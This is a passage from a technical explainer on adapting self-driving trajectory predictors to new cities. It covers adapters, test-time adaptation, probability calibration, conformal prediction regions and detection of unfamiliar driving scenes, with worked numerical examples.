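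With few parameters to adjust, an adapter is less likely to memorise a small local dataset. It also avoids forgetting, because removing it restores the original predictor exactly. The vehicle must select the right adapter, which is easy at a city boundary and harder when behaviour changes with the weather or an event such as a football match. An adapter may also be too limited for a large change. If the original network has discarded the feature that distinguishes two kinds of junction, a small correction in a later layer cannot recover it.

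Meta-learning trains the network to adapt. In each round of training, the predictor adapts to a few examples from one of the known places, as if that place were new, and is then scored on other examples from it. The network thus learns features that need only a small correction in a new place. Poibrenski and colleagues compared their method with a version of Trajectron++ that uses Bayesian regression in an adaptive layer of this kind.

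A single correction shows how Bayesian regression works. Suppose that drivers' stopping positions typically differ between towns by 1 m, and that individual drivers in one town vary by 2 m. Before any local data, the best correction is zero. After n stops that end 1.5 m further on than predicted, on average, it is

1.5 m · n / (n + 2² / 1²) = 1.5 m · n / (n + 4)

The correction is 0.3 m after one stop, 0.75 m after four and 1.25 m after twenty. One unusual driver therefore has little effect on the predictions, but the correction grows as evidence accumulates. The expected difference of 1 m comes from the towns used in training. If those towns were all alike, it would be too small and the predictor would adapt too slowly.

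Poibrenski and colleagues' comparison gives some evidence that a few true paths can help more than many pseudo-labels. Their self-training method had the lowest average error over 20 transfers between five pedestrian scenes. But the adaptive version of Trajectron++, which received a small set of true paths from the destination scene, did better on both transfers between ETH and Hotel. These two scenes differ most, because people walk mainly up and down the picture in one and across it in the other. Results from these small pedestrian scenes may not hold for a car park or a motorway junction.

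### Adapting while the vehicle drives

In test-time adaptation, the predictor keeps learning while the vehicle is driving. Six seconds after each prediction, the vehicle's sensors have recorded what the road user did, so the program can compare the prediction with the actual movement and adjust some of the predictor's parameters. This needs no separate data collection and can adapt the predictor to changes such as roadworks or snow.

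Adaptation can improve predictions for later cars at similar junctions, but it comes too late for the first car. At ten predictions a second, the predictor makes 60 predictions for that car before the first complete path is available, and by then the car has probably left the junction. The first second of the path is available sooner, but it shows little about a turn.

Similar examples also arrive together. A car in view for 20 seconds yields about 140 nearly identical examples. After 15 minutes in a traffic jam, most of the recent examples are cars that hardly moved, and a model that adapts quickly will predict that the next car in free-flowing traffic will stop. Smaller update steps and a stored sample of older examples reduce this effect, but they also slow the response to a real change.

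Missing paths can also bias the result. A car that turns into a side street often disappears behind a building, while one that goes straight stays in view. Suppose that 40 of 100 cars turn and the vehicle loses sight of half of those 40 within six seconds. The completed paths then contain 20 turns and 60 straight drives, so the share of turns is 25% instead of 40%. The update should also use partial paths, at least as a record of which way the car had started to go. The same bias affects fine-tuning on recordings from a vehicle, though recordings from drones and roadside cameras may avoid it.

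The hardest problem is validation. A test on 3,000 U-turns that shows a miss rate below 0.1% does so for only one set of parameters. A predictor that adapts every few seconds no longer has the parameters that were tested, and two vehicles that start the day with the same software may make different predictions for the same scene by the evening. Limiting adaptation to a few parameters with fixed bounds reduces the problem, because the developer can test the extremes in advance.

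Separating learning from driving is usually safer. The vehicles collect completed paths, the developer updates the predictor centrally, and the new version has to pass fixed tests from both the old and the new city before it replaces the current one. It can also run in the vehicles for a while without influencing the planner. With this approach, the predictor can't adapt within minutes, so information about a sudden change, such as a closed lane, has to reach it through the map or the perception software.

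### Choosing by the data available

Developers can combine these methods. Training on all road users is always a sensible first step because it uses recordings they already have. If they have even a modest number of completed paths, they should try an adapter or a cautious fine-tuning run before self-training.

| Data from the new place | Method | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a stand-in from a similar place | Choose training data by similarity | One encoder and a few transfer tests | The score may rank similar candidates wrongly |
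| None | Road-aligned or polynomial paths | Retraining, sometimes a small loss in the old city | Local habits and base rates stay wrong |
| None | Physics-guided causal model | A new design and more computing time per prediction | Little gain if the training data are already varied |
| Short tracks without futures | Self-training | Repeated prediction and training | Existing biases get stronger |
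| A few completed paths | Adapter or meta-learned layer | A little training per city, or training on many places in advance | The correction is too limited for a large change |
| Many completed paths | Fine-tuning with old examples in the mix | Full training and tests in both places | The predictor forgets the old city or memorises local junctions |
| A continuous stream of completed paths | Test-time adaptation | Constant monitoring and repeated validation | Late, repetitive and missing paths mislead a model that nobody has tested in its current state |

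## Correcting the probabilities and the stated uncertainty

If the predicted paths are accurate but their probabilities or spreads are wrong, a developer can correct the network's output rather than change the network itself through reweighting or fine-tuning. This usually takes far less data than retraining, because it adjusts a few numbers instead of millions.

### Good paths with wrong probabilities

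A best-of-K loss trains the paths and their probabilities with separate terms, so a predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) compares several predictors on the original Argoverse dataset. All had a minADE between 0.60 and 0.63 m, but their expected calibration error ranged from 0% (after rounding) to 5%. This error is the average absolute gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across bins of similar predictions, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

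Some distance scores can even improve when the probabilities are wrong. One of them averages the errors of all the predicted paths, weighted by their probabilities. If 70% of cars go straight, 30% turn and the two paths end 15 m apart, a predictor with the correct probabilities has an average error of 0.7 · 0.3 · 15 + 0.3 · 0.7 · 15 = 6.3 m. One that gives going straight a probability of 100% has a lower average error, 0.3 · 15 = 4.5 m. This may be why the best-calibrated predictor in the comparison had a worse weighted final error than HiVT, the network it builds on (4.33 m against 4.10 m). In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues write that calibration has received "far less attention" than the estimation of uncertainty in general.

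Better probabilities also barely change most benchmark scores. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) checks a predictor's six candidate paths against traffic rules and adjusts only their probabilities. For one predictor on Argoverse 2, the adjustment reduced the average error of the most probable path, including the Brier penalty, by 0.3% overall and 1.6% for buses.

### A reliability table for each slice

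A reliability table lists each bin with its predicted and observed frequency. In this invented example, a predictor estimates the probability that an approaching car will turn at a junction, and some junctions have a car park nearby.

| Average predicted probability | Junctions with a car park | Other junctions | All junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% of 100 cars turned | 4% of 900 | 5% of 1,000 |
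| 30% | 60% of 200 | 22.5% of 800 | 30% of 1,000 |
| 80% | 95% of 100 | 76% of 400 | 80% of 500 |

At junctions with a car park, the calibration error is 20 percentage points, and the predictor underestimates turns in every row. It slightly overestimates them at other junctions, so the errors cancel out in the last column and the calibration error over all junctions is zero. A developer should keep the sign of each difference, which the expected calibration error discards.

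The slices have to depend on information available to the predictor at the time. If several of the six paths lead into the side street, the developer should add up their probabilities before filling in the table, because the planner needs the overall probability that the car will turn.

Calibration error makes a predictor look worse on small slices than it is. With 25 cars in a bin and a true probability of 30%, the observed share typically differs from 30% by 9 percentage points through chance alone. The calibration error adds up the sizes of these differences, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets a poor score on a small slice.

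### Correcting the base rate

When a manoeuvre is more common in the new place but the lead-up to it looks the same, a short formula corrects the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a turn, given the input X, are

P(turn | X) / P(straight | X) = [P(X | turn) / P(X | straight)] · [P(turn) / P(straight)]

The first factor measures how strongly the cues point to a turn, and a pure base-rate shift leaves it unchanged. The second factor, the prior odds, depends only on the base rates. Therefore

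new odds = old odds · (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the slowing-car example from the section on biased training data, 10% of cars turn in the training city and 40% in the new one. The prior odds rise from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six. The predictor gives a slowing car a 31% chance of turning, which is odds of 0.44. Multiplying by six gives odds of 2.67, or 73%, which is the correct probability in the new city. The same factor corrects the prediction for a car that does not slow.

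With more than two manoeuvres, the developer multiplies each path's probability by the new base rate of its manoeuvre divided by the old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a predictor gives two straight paths 40% and 29% and a turning path 31%. If the base rate of going straight falls from 90% to 60% and that of turning rises from 10% to 40%, the corrected probabilities are 16%, 11% and 73%. The correction cannot add a path, so if none of the six predicted paths leads into the side street, the prediction still omits the turn.

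The same formula can undo reweighting. If turns are given nine times the weight during training, the network predicts an 80% chance that a slowing car will turn, which is odds of 4. Dividing the odds by nine gives 0.44, which is again a probability of 31%. For the new city, the developer also multiplies the odds by six.

Dividing by nine is correct only if the training weights had their full effect, which they may not in a large network. A reliability table from the training city shows whether the corrected probabilities are accurate. Weights based on prediction error are harder to undo because they vary between cases of the same manoeuvre, so no single factor reverses them.

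### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The formula needs the new base rate, and a developer may have only short tracks that end before the cars turn or drive on. These can be enough. In the training city, 80% of turning cars slow down, as do 20% of the others. If 44% of cars slow down in the new city, the share q that turns must satisfy

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.44, so q = 0.4

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a general version of this method, which uses the classifier's confusion matrix. The matrix shows how often the classifier predicts each class when a given class is the true one.

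A more common method is expectation maximisation (EM), which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) attributes to Saerens and colleagues (2002). EM starts with the old base rate and averages the predictions for all cars in the new city. It uses that average as the new base rate in the formula, corrects every prediction, and repeats. In the example, the estimate rises from 15% to 21%, 26% and 30%, reaches 39% after ten rounds, and settles at 40%.

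Self-training, which also starts from the model's own predictions, can move the probability of a turn in the wrong direction. EM avoids this because it holds the relation between slowing and turning fixed and changes only the base rate of turns. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) presents a method that updates the base-rate estimate as new cases arrive.

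*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is certain to find the true base rates only if the classifier is fully calibrated, and that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate. A developer should therefore correct the classifier's probabilities in the old city before running EM.

The correction fails if people also behave differently within each manoeuvre. Suppose that 10% of cars turn in the new town, as in the training city, but a speed bump makes half of the cars going straight slow down. The share of slowing cars is now 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 53%. Both methods treat the extra slowing as a sign of more turning and estimate that 55% of cars turn. The corrected probability that a slowing car will turn is then 83%, when only 15% of slowing cars turn. The uncorrected 31% was much closer, and a vehicle that relied on the 83% would pull out in front of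 cars that are going straight.

A small sample of completed paths can distinguish this town from one where more cars turn, which the short tracks cannot do. Among 200 independent cars, an observed share of turning cars of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which rules out 55%. Using a label-free estimate on the road without such a check would be reckless.

### Temperature scaling and rescaled spreads

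Networks are often overconfident even without a shift in base rates. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, T. The network calculates a score zₖ for each path and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by T first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. With two outcomes and T = 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%, and 31% becomes 40%.

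Temperature scaling never changes the order of the paths, so it cannot replace the base-rate correction. No positive T turns 31% into 73%, because the result stays below 50%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found, on image data, that the average predicted probabilities of the classes stay systematically wrong after temperature scaling, so it adds a separate constant for each class. For manoeuvres, such constants would correct a model that consistently underestimates the probability of turning.

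In *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), a separate temperature for each prediction horizon reduced the calibration error for pedestrians from 8.6% to 6.4%. Spatial label smoothing, which changes the training targets to discourage overconfidence, reduced it to 4.6%. Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can fit any non-decreasing curve from predicted to observed frequencies. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applies it, along with two alternatives, to lane-change probabilities whose calibration error was already below 10%.

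The spread around each path needs its own correction. If a predictor gives a standard deviation of 1 m but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m, multiplying the spread by 1.5 corrects it on average. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) fits one such factor for each future time step, using 10% of its pedestrian data. This scaling doesn't change the paths or their probabilities, so if the predictor underestimates the probability that a pedestrian will cross, that error remains.

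### Ensembles and evidential models

Corrections after training apply the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar scenes, but a good predictor should be less certain in unfamiliar ones. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and combines their predictions, and the spread of those predictions gives a measure of this added uncertainty. If three networks estimate the probability of a turn at 10%, 50% and 90%, their average is 50%, the same as if all three had estimated 50%. The wide spread in the first case suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, whereas in the second case all the networks predict that the car is as likely to turn as not.

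*Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) measures overall uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is highest when the distribution is most spread out. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves a measure of how much they disagree. In the example, the total is 0.69 in both cases, but disagreement accounts for 0.24 of it in the first and none in the second.

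In ensembles of three predictors tested on nuScenes, the correlation between total uncertainty and minADE was between 0.21 and 0.39, so uncertainty explained at most 15% of the variation in error. The correlation fell in most tests with altered inputs, such as shuffling a vehicle's past positions or deleting three-quarters of the lanes. Ensembles of three different predictors held up best, probably because different designs are less likely to make the same mistakes. These alterations resemble sensor faults more than a move to a new city, where the input looks normal but drivers behave differently.

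Evidential models estimate uncertainty with a single network. The model of Marvi and colleagues outputs a positive number αₖ for each path, which acts like a count of supporting cases. The probability of path k is αₖ / S and the uncertainty is K / S, where S is the sum of the counts and K is the number of paths. Counts of 7, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% with an uncertainty of 0.3. Counts of 70, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities with an uncertainty of 0.03. During training, a penalty reduces the counts for wrong paths towards a minimum.

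*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) presents a different design, called SHIFT. It chooses among 415 fixed paths, and its last layer assigns higher uncertainty to inputs further from the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error from both studies.

| Predictor | Training and test data | Calibration error |
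|---|---|---|
| CoverNet (the basis of SHIFT) | nuScenes | 5% |
| SHIFT | nuScenes | 2% |
| HiVT | Argoverse 1 | 4% |
| Ensemble | Argoverse 1 | 4% |
| Dropout, left on during prediction | Argoverse 1 | 5% |
| Evidential | Argoverse 1 | 0% |
| Evidential | Argoverse 2 | 1% |

The evidential model is much better calibrated than the ensemble, which is no better calibrated than HiVT alone. However, each predictor in the table was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these results don't show how well calibrated it would be on a different one. The two studies' figures are also not comparable, because choosing among 415 fixed paths is a different task from weighting six predicted ones.

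Manas and colleagues tested SHIFT between Boston and Singapore, but they report log-likelihood, not calibration error. In Singapore, negative log-likelihood was 0.24 higher for the version trained in Boston than for the one trained in Singapore. In Boston, it was 0.35 higher for the version trained in Singapore than for the one trained in Boston. The probability assigned to the true path was therefore typically 21% and 30% lower, respectively. Part of that drop may come from identifying the right path less often, which recalibration would not fix.

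### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each case, for example by the distance between the predicted and true endpoints.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up.
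4. Draw a circle with this radius around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration cases, the radius is the 90th smallest error. The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the radius at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor gets a large radius. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied this step to an ensemble and a dropout model, which brought the coverage of both close to the 95% target.

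The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drew 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 nuScenes tracks each. Their predictor assumes constant speed and heading for six seconds. The standard radius averaged 24.0 m, and it covered at least 90% of the other tracks for only 55% of the calibration sets. With a larger radius, averaging 26.8 m, every set reached that coverage.

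Coverage is also an average over situations. If the region covers 97.5% of straight drives and 60% of turns, and one case in five is a turn, the overall coverage is 90%. A developer can reduce this gap by calculating a separate radius for each slice of the data, such as cars that slow down before a junction.

### How the guarantee breaks

In a new city, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose that errors along and across the road follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of σ. The distance error r then has a Rayleigh distribution:

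P(error ≤ r) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

With σ = 2 m, a circle of radius 4.3 m covers 90% of cases. If errors in the new city are 1.5 times as large, the share of cases outside that circle rises from 0.1 to 0.1^(1/1.5²) = 0.36, so coverage falls to 64%. The developer would need a radius of 6.4 m to restore 90% coverage.

Long and colleagues measured almost the same drop on nuScenes. They calibrated the radius on vehicles going straight and tested it on turning ones. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m, a factor of 1.47, and coverage fell to 66.9%. The Rayleigh formula gives coverage of 65.5% for that factor.

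The constant-velocity predictor's error was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore (23.9 m and 23.7 m). According to the paper, this is because the error depends on how vehicles move rather than on the city. The neural networks described earlier, however, lost accuracy between the same two cities.

The share of difficult cases can also change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides prediction errors into a low and a high group. For one older predictor, the high group made up 5.9% of cases on the motorway dataset NGSIM and 32.6% on the city dataset nuScenes. A radius that covers 90% of the motorway cases can leave out the whole high group, while one that covers 90% of the city cases has to include much of it.

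### Adaptive and shift-aware regions

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the region as results arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) uses it to plan around moving road users. The basic method starts with a permitted failure rate of 10%. Each hit might raise that rate by 0.1 percentage points, for example, which shrinks the region slightly, and each miss would then lower it by 0.9 points. Nine hits and one miss cancel out, so the region settles at a size that misses one case in ten.

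This method doesn't need an estimate of the shift, but like test-time adaptation, it responds only after errors occur. Because the 10% is an average over time, successes in a traffic jam can offset misses at junctions.

Shift-aware methods enlarge the region in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses an allowance for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the developer uses the radius that covers 95% of calibration cases to be sure of covering 90% of new ones. This works only for small shifts. In the Rayleigh example, the distance is 29 points, so the radius would have to cover 119% of calibration cases, which is impossible.

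Long and colleagues add a margin, in metres, to cover cases where all errors grow by a limited amount. The table shows the results for turning vehicles after calibration on vehicles driving straight.

| Method | Allowance | Coverage of turns | Calibration sets that reach 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Average guarantee | 5 m and 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 30.2 m |
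| Guarantee for nearly every set | 8 m | 91.8% | 97% | 31.1 m |
| Guarantee for nearly every set | 5 m and 5% | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

All three shift-aware versions restore the average coverage, but the developer has to supply the allowance. An allowance of 8 m works here because the errors at the 90% level differ by 9.5 m. The developer would have to guess that difference without data from the new place. If there were enough completed paths to measure it, the developer could recalibrate on those paths instead, which would give a radius of about 30 m for the turning vehicles.

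A planner also needs to avoid several road users over several seconds. If it uses a separate 90% region for each of five road users and the prediction errors are independent, all five stay inside their regions only 59% of the time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) therefore calibrates one bound that accounts for distribution shift across all road users and time steps together, which makes the individual regions larger.

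The planner's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If a vehicle starts to leave more room, other drivers may take the gaps it used to fill. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates the regions on data collected with the new planner and repeats this until the regions stop changing.

### The cost of wider regions

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that overconfident models can lead to collisions, while underconfident ones can stop a robot from completing its task. An underconfident self-driving vehicle yields too often. Suppose it needs a six-second gap to pull out of a side street, and cars pass at random, one every five seconds on average. About 30% of gaps are long enough. If the uncertainty radius around each car's predicted position grows by 10 m and the cars travel at 10 m/s, the vehicle has to wait one second longer after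 each car and leave one second more before the next. It now needs eight seconds, and only 20% of gaps are long enough.

Better calibration can still be worth longer travel times. In tests on pedestrian data, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often when the predicted spreads were much better calibrated, though routes and travel times were moderately longer. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

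A large part of the extra area comes from using a single circle. In the scoring example from the beginning, the straight path and the true right turn end 15 m apart. If a quarter of the cars turn, a circle around the straight endpoint needs a radius of about 15 m to contain 90% of the cars, and it covers some 700 m². If the model predicts both paths well enough that cars end within 3 m of one of the two endpoints, two circles with a 3 m radius cover only 57 m² in total. To calibrate these circles, the developer scores each case by the distance from the car's final position to the nearest predicted endpoint. The area shrinks only if the model predicts a path for the turn. If it has not learned to predict one into the side street, calibration can only enlarge the circles around the straight paths until they reach the turning cars.

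## Detecting unfamiliar situations while driving

Wider prediction regions make a vehicle more cautious in every scene, but it needs the extra caution mainly where its predictor is unreliable. An alarm that detects unfamiliar scenes could limit the extra caution to those scenes. The alarm has to score each scene before anyone knows the outcome, using only the recent tracks and the map. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a snow-covered junction, where friction, visibility and the behaviour of other drivers all differ from the training data. They warn that a predictor's accuracy can collapse there even though its paths still look plausible and its stated uncertainty does not rise.

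### Four kinds of score

Most detectors of unfamiliar input were designed for image classification, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft that use cameras to land. Researchers have adapted four kinds of detection score to trajectory prediction.

| Score | A scene gets a high score when | Extra computation | Typical failure |
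|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | several networks predict different things | a full run of every additional network | the networks share the same mistake |
| Reconstruction error | a network that compresses the input cannot rebuild it | one run of a second network | complicated scenes look unfamiliar and simple ones familiar |
| Feature density | its internal features lie far from those of the training cases | very little | the predictor has discarded the feature that differs |
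| Gradient size | the network's features would have to change a lot to fit the scene | one run of an extra decoder and one gradient | the score can point the wrong way if training went badly |

Ensembles take the longest to run. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) measured 38.7 ms for an ensemble, 29.4 ms for dropout, and about 5 ms for monitors that need only one run of the predictor.

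Reconstruction error mainly measures how complicated the motion is. The path of a car driving straight at a steady speed is easy to reconstruct from a few numbers, even in a city absent from the training data, while the path of a car swerving around a parked van in the training city is much harder to reconstruct.

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) uses feature density to detect unfamiliar scenes. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the features that the predictor's encoder produces for the training cases, then flags scenes whose features have low density under this mixture. If the encoder learned to ignore the colour of traffic lights, a scene with an unusual signal gets the same features as an ordinary one, and so the same score.

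### The Shifts dataset

Researchers often test these scores on the motion prediction part of the Shifts dataset, which Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built from recordings by the self-driving group at Yandex, a Russian technology company. This part has 600,000 scenes from six places. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to predict. The training scenes all come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted scenes for final testing come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include rain and snow, while a separate test set has other dry-weather scenes from Moscow.

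The shift reduces accuracy. One of the original baselines, an ensemble of five networks, had a minFDE of 1.64 m on the Moscow test scenes and 2.28 m on the shifted ones, an increase of 39%. A useful alarm score should therefore be higher on the shifted scenes.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two shifted scenes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The shifted scene scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Ranking every shifted scene above every familiar one gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

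On Shifts, the original baselines' uncertainty scores detected unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC between 49% and 53%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the future is highly uncertain in all the scenes. Even in a familiar city such as Moscow, a car at a junction can go several ways, which can make the extra uncertainty of a new city hard to detect.

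### Forecasting the past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, obtained a much better result from the gradient of a loss. The usual training loss needs the true future, which the vehicle doesn't have yet, so they use a prediction task that the vehicle can check at once:

1. Split the observed past into an earlier and a later half. In Shifts, these have 12 and 13 positions.
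2. Stretch each half by interpolation to the length that the predictor expects, 25 positions.
3. Run the earlier half and the map through the predictor's own encoder, whose parameters stay fixed.
4. Use an extra decoder, trained for this task, to predict the later half as a mixture of possible paths.
5. Compute the loss L, the negative log-likelihood of the later half that the vehicle really observed.
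6. Compute the gradient of L with respect to h, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer, and take its length as the score, S = ‖∂L/∂h‖.

The original predictor doesn't change, so its accuracy can't drop. The stretching makes every car appear to move at about half its real speed, but this happens in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

The gradient measures how strongly the network would have to change its features to fit what happened. It can be large when the loss is not. Suppose the decoder predicts a single position along the road with a spread of 1 m, and the car ends up 1 m away from it. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 0.5, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position is 1. If the spread is 0.5 m and the car is 0.77 m away, the loss is again 0.5, because the narrower spread lowers it as much as the larger error relative to that spread raises it. But the gradient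 is 3.1. The gradient gives more weight to errors in confident predictions, which may be one reason why it works better than the loss for detecting unfamiliar situations.

On the Shifts dataset, the gradient score had an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the earlier method, feature density. De Vita and colleagues also tried other tasks for the extra decoder and other ways to turn the result into a score.

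| Task of the extra decoder | Loss itself | Gradient at the last layer | Gradient at the encoder's output | Gradient for all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole past | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Rebuild a randomly hidden half | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Predict the later half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The loss is useless as a score in every row. Only the forecasting task combined with the gradient at the last layer scores above about 60%, reaching 71%. If the researchers chose that layer because it did best on the test scenes, 71% is somewhat too high an estimate for new scenes.

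They also tested the method on the original Argoverse dataset by removing a type of motion from the training data and treating it as unfamiliar in the test. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of three standard outlier detectors that used the predictor's features.

| Removed from training | Gradient score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
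| Speeds above the median | 79.2% | 70.8% |

These results are less convincing than those on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues report that the removed manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, and that results varied more between training runs. They suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. An AUROC above 70% is hard to reconcile with smaller gradients unless low scores triggered the alarm. A developer would need examples of the shift to know whether high or low scores should trigger it, but an alarm for unknown situations has to work without such examples.

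A third test measured how well the score predicted crashes of a simulated vehicle one second in advance. Its AUROC was 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout, compared with 67.9% and 91.1% for the best alternative at each location. Computing the score took 3 to 4 ms. With one second of warning, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² can stop for a stationary obstacle, because it needs 8.3 m and has 10 m. At 15 m/s, it would need 18.8 m and have only 15 m. The simulated crashes involve unusual motion just before the impact, so they are probably easier to recognise than a new city.

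### What 71% means in use

An AUROC says nothing about how many alarms are correct, because it doesn't depend on how common shifted scenes are. For a rough estimate, suppose that the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow two bell curves of equal spread. An AUROC of 71% then means that the centres of the curves are 0.78 standard deviations apart:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2), so d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.71) = 0.78

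Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. To limit false alarms to 5% of familiar scenes, the developer sets the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average score for familiar scenes. This threshold is 0.86 standard deviations above the average for shifted scenes, so only 19% of them score higher.

If 2% of all scenes are shifted, 10,000 scenes produce the following alarms.

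| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 200 | 39 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 490 |

Of the 529 alarms, 39 (about 7%) are correct. The vehicle gets no warning in the other 161 shifted scenes. Lowering the threshold would detect more of them, but detecting 80% would also trigger false alarms in 52% of familiar scenes.

When the same alarm goes off, it is much more likely to be correct on a test set with more shifted scenes. The averages that Malinin and colleagues published imply that about a fifth of the final test scenes in Shifts are shifted. At that share, 49% of the alarms would be correct.

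Single unfamiliar scenes, such as one with an overturned lorry, are also the hardest to detect because the vehicle cannot average its scores over many scenes. It can do so when a whole city is unfamiliar. With 25 independent scenes, the random variation of the average is a fifth as large as for one scene, so the same method would detect the new city 99% of the time at the same 5% false-alarm rate. In practice it would need more than 25, because consecutive scenes resemble one another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends detecting both single unfamiliar inputs and shifts in the overall data.

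### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong predictions

A planner needs an indication of whether a prediction is wrong, and an unfamiliar scene does not always cause an error. A straight road in Tel Aviv may differ from the predictor's training data, but the cars on it still follow their lanes. Malinin and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate on some shifted data and perform poorly on kinds of data that are in the training set but under-represented there.

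Suppose the predictor is wrong in 30% of unfamiliar scenes and 3% of familiar ones. If 200 of 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar, it makes 60 errors in those scenes and 294 in the other 9,800. Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar scene and no familiar ones would catch only 17% of the errors, and the predictions would be correct in 70% of the scenes it flagged.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In the paper's experiments, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety, and these scores didn't identify the monitor that was best at finding errors.

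Imbalance causes errors that these alarms miss. In the earlier example, a network that treated all junctions alike predicted a 12.5% chance of turning at the rare junctions, where 60% of drivers turn. If the network gives rare and ordinary junctions the same features, a density score can't tell them apart. An alarm set to sound in 5% of familiar scenes will then sound in about 5% of scenes at the rare junctions, although the predicted chance of turning there is always far too low.

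The tests penalize alarms at the rare junctions. These junctions are in the training data, so they count as familiar and every alarm there counts as false. To catch errors caused by imbalance, developers should instead score the alarm against the prediction error in each slice of the data.

A self-driving vehicle also cannot detect a change in base rates from a single scene. A slowing car looks the same where 31% of slowing cars turn as where 73% do, so the vehicle has to observe how often slowing cars turn.

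### Checking predictions against what happened

Once the vehicle has observed the path a road user took, it can compute the prediction error. This is too late to correct that prediction, but it can show within seconds or minutes that the predictor has become unreliable in the current surroundings.

A standard method for finding such a change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each error e, it updates a running total:

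S_new = max(0, S_old + log [g(e) / f(e)])

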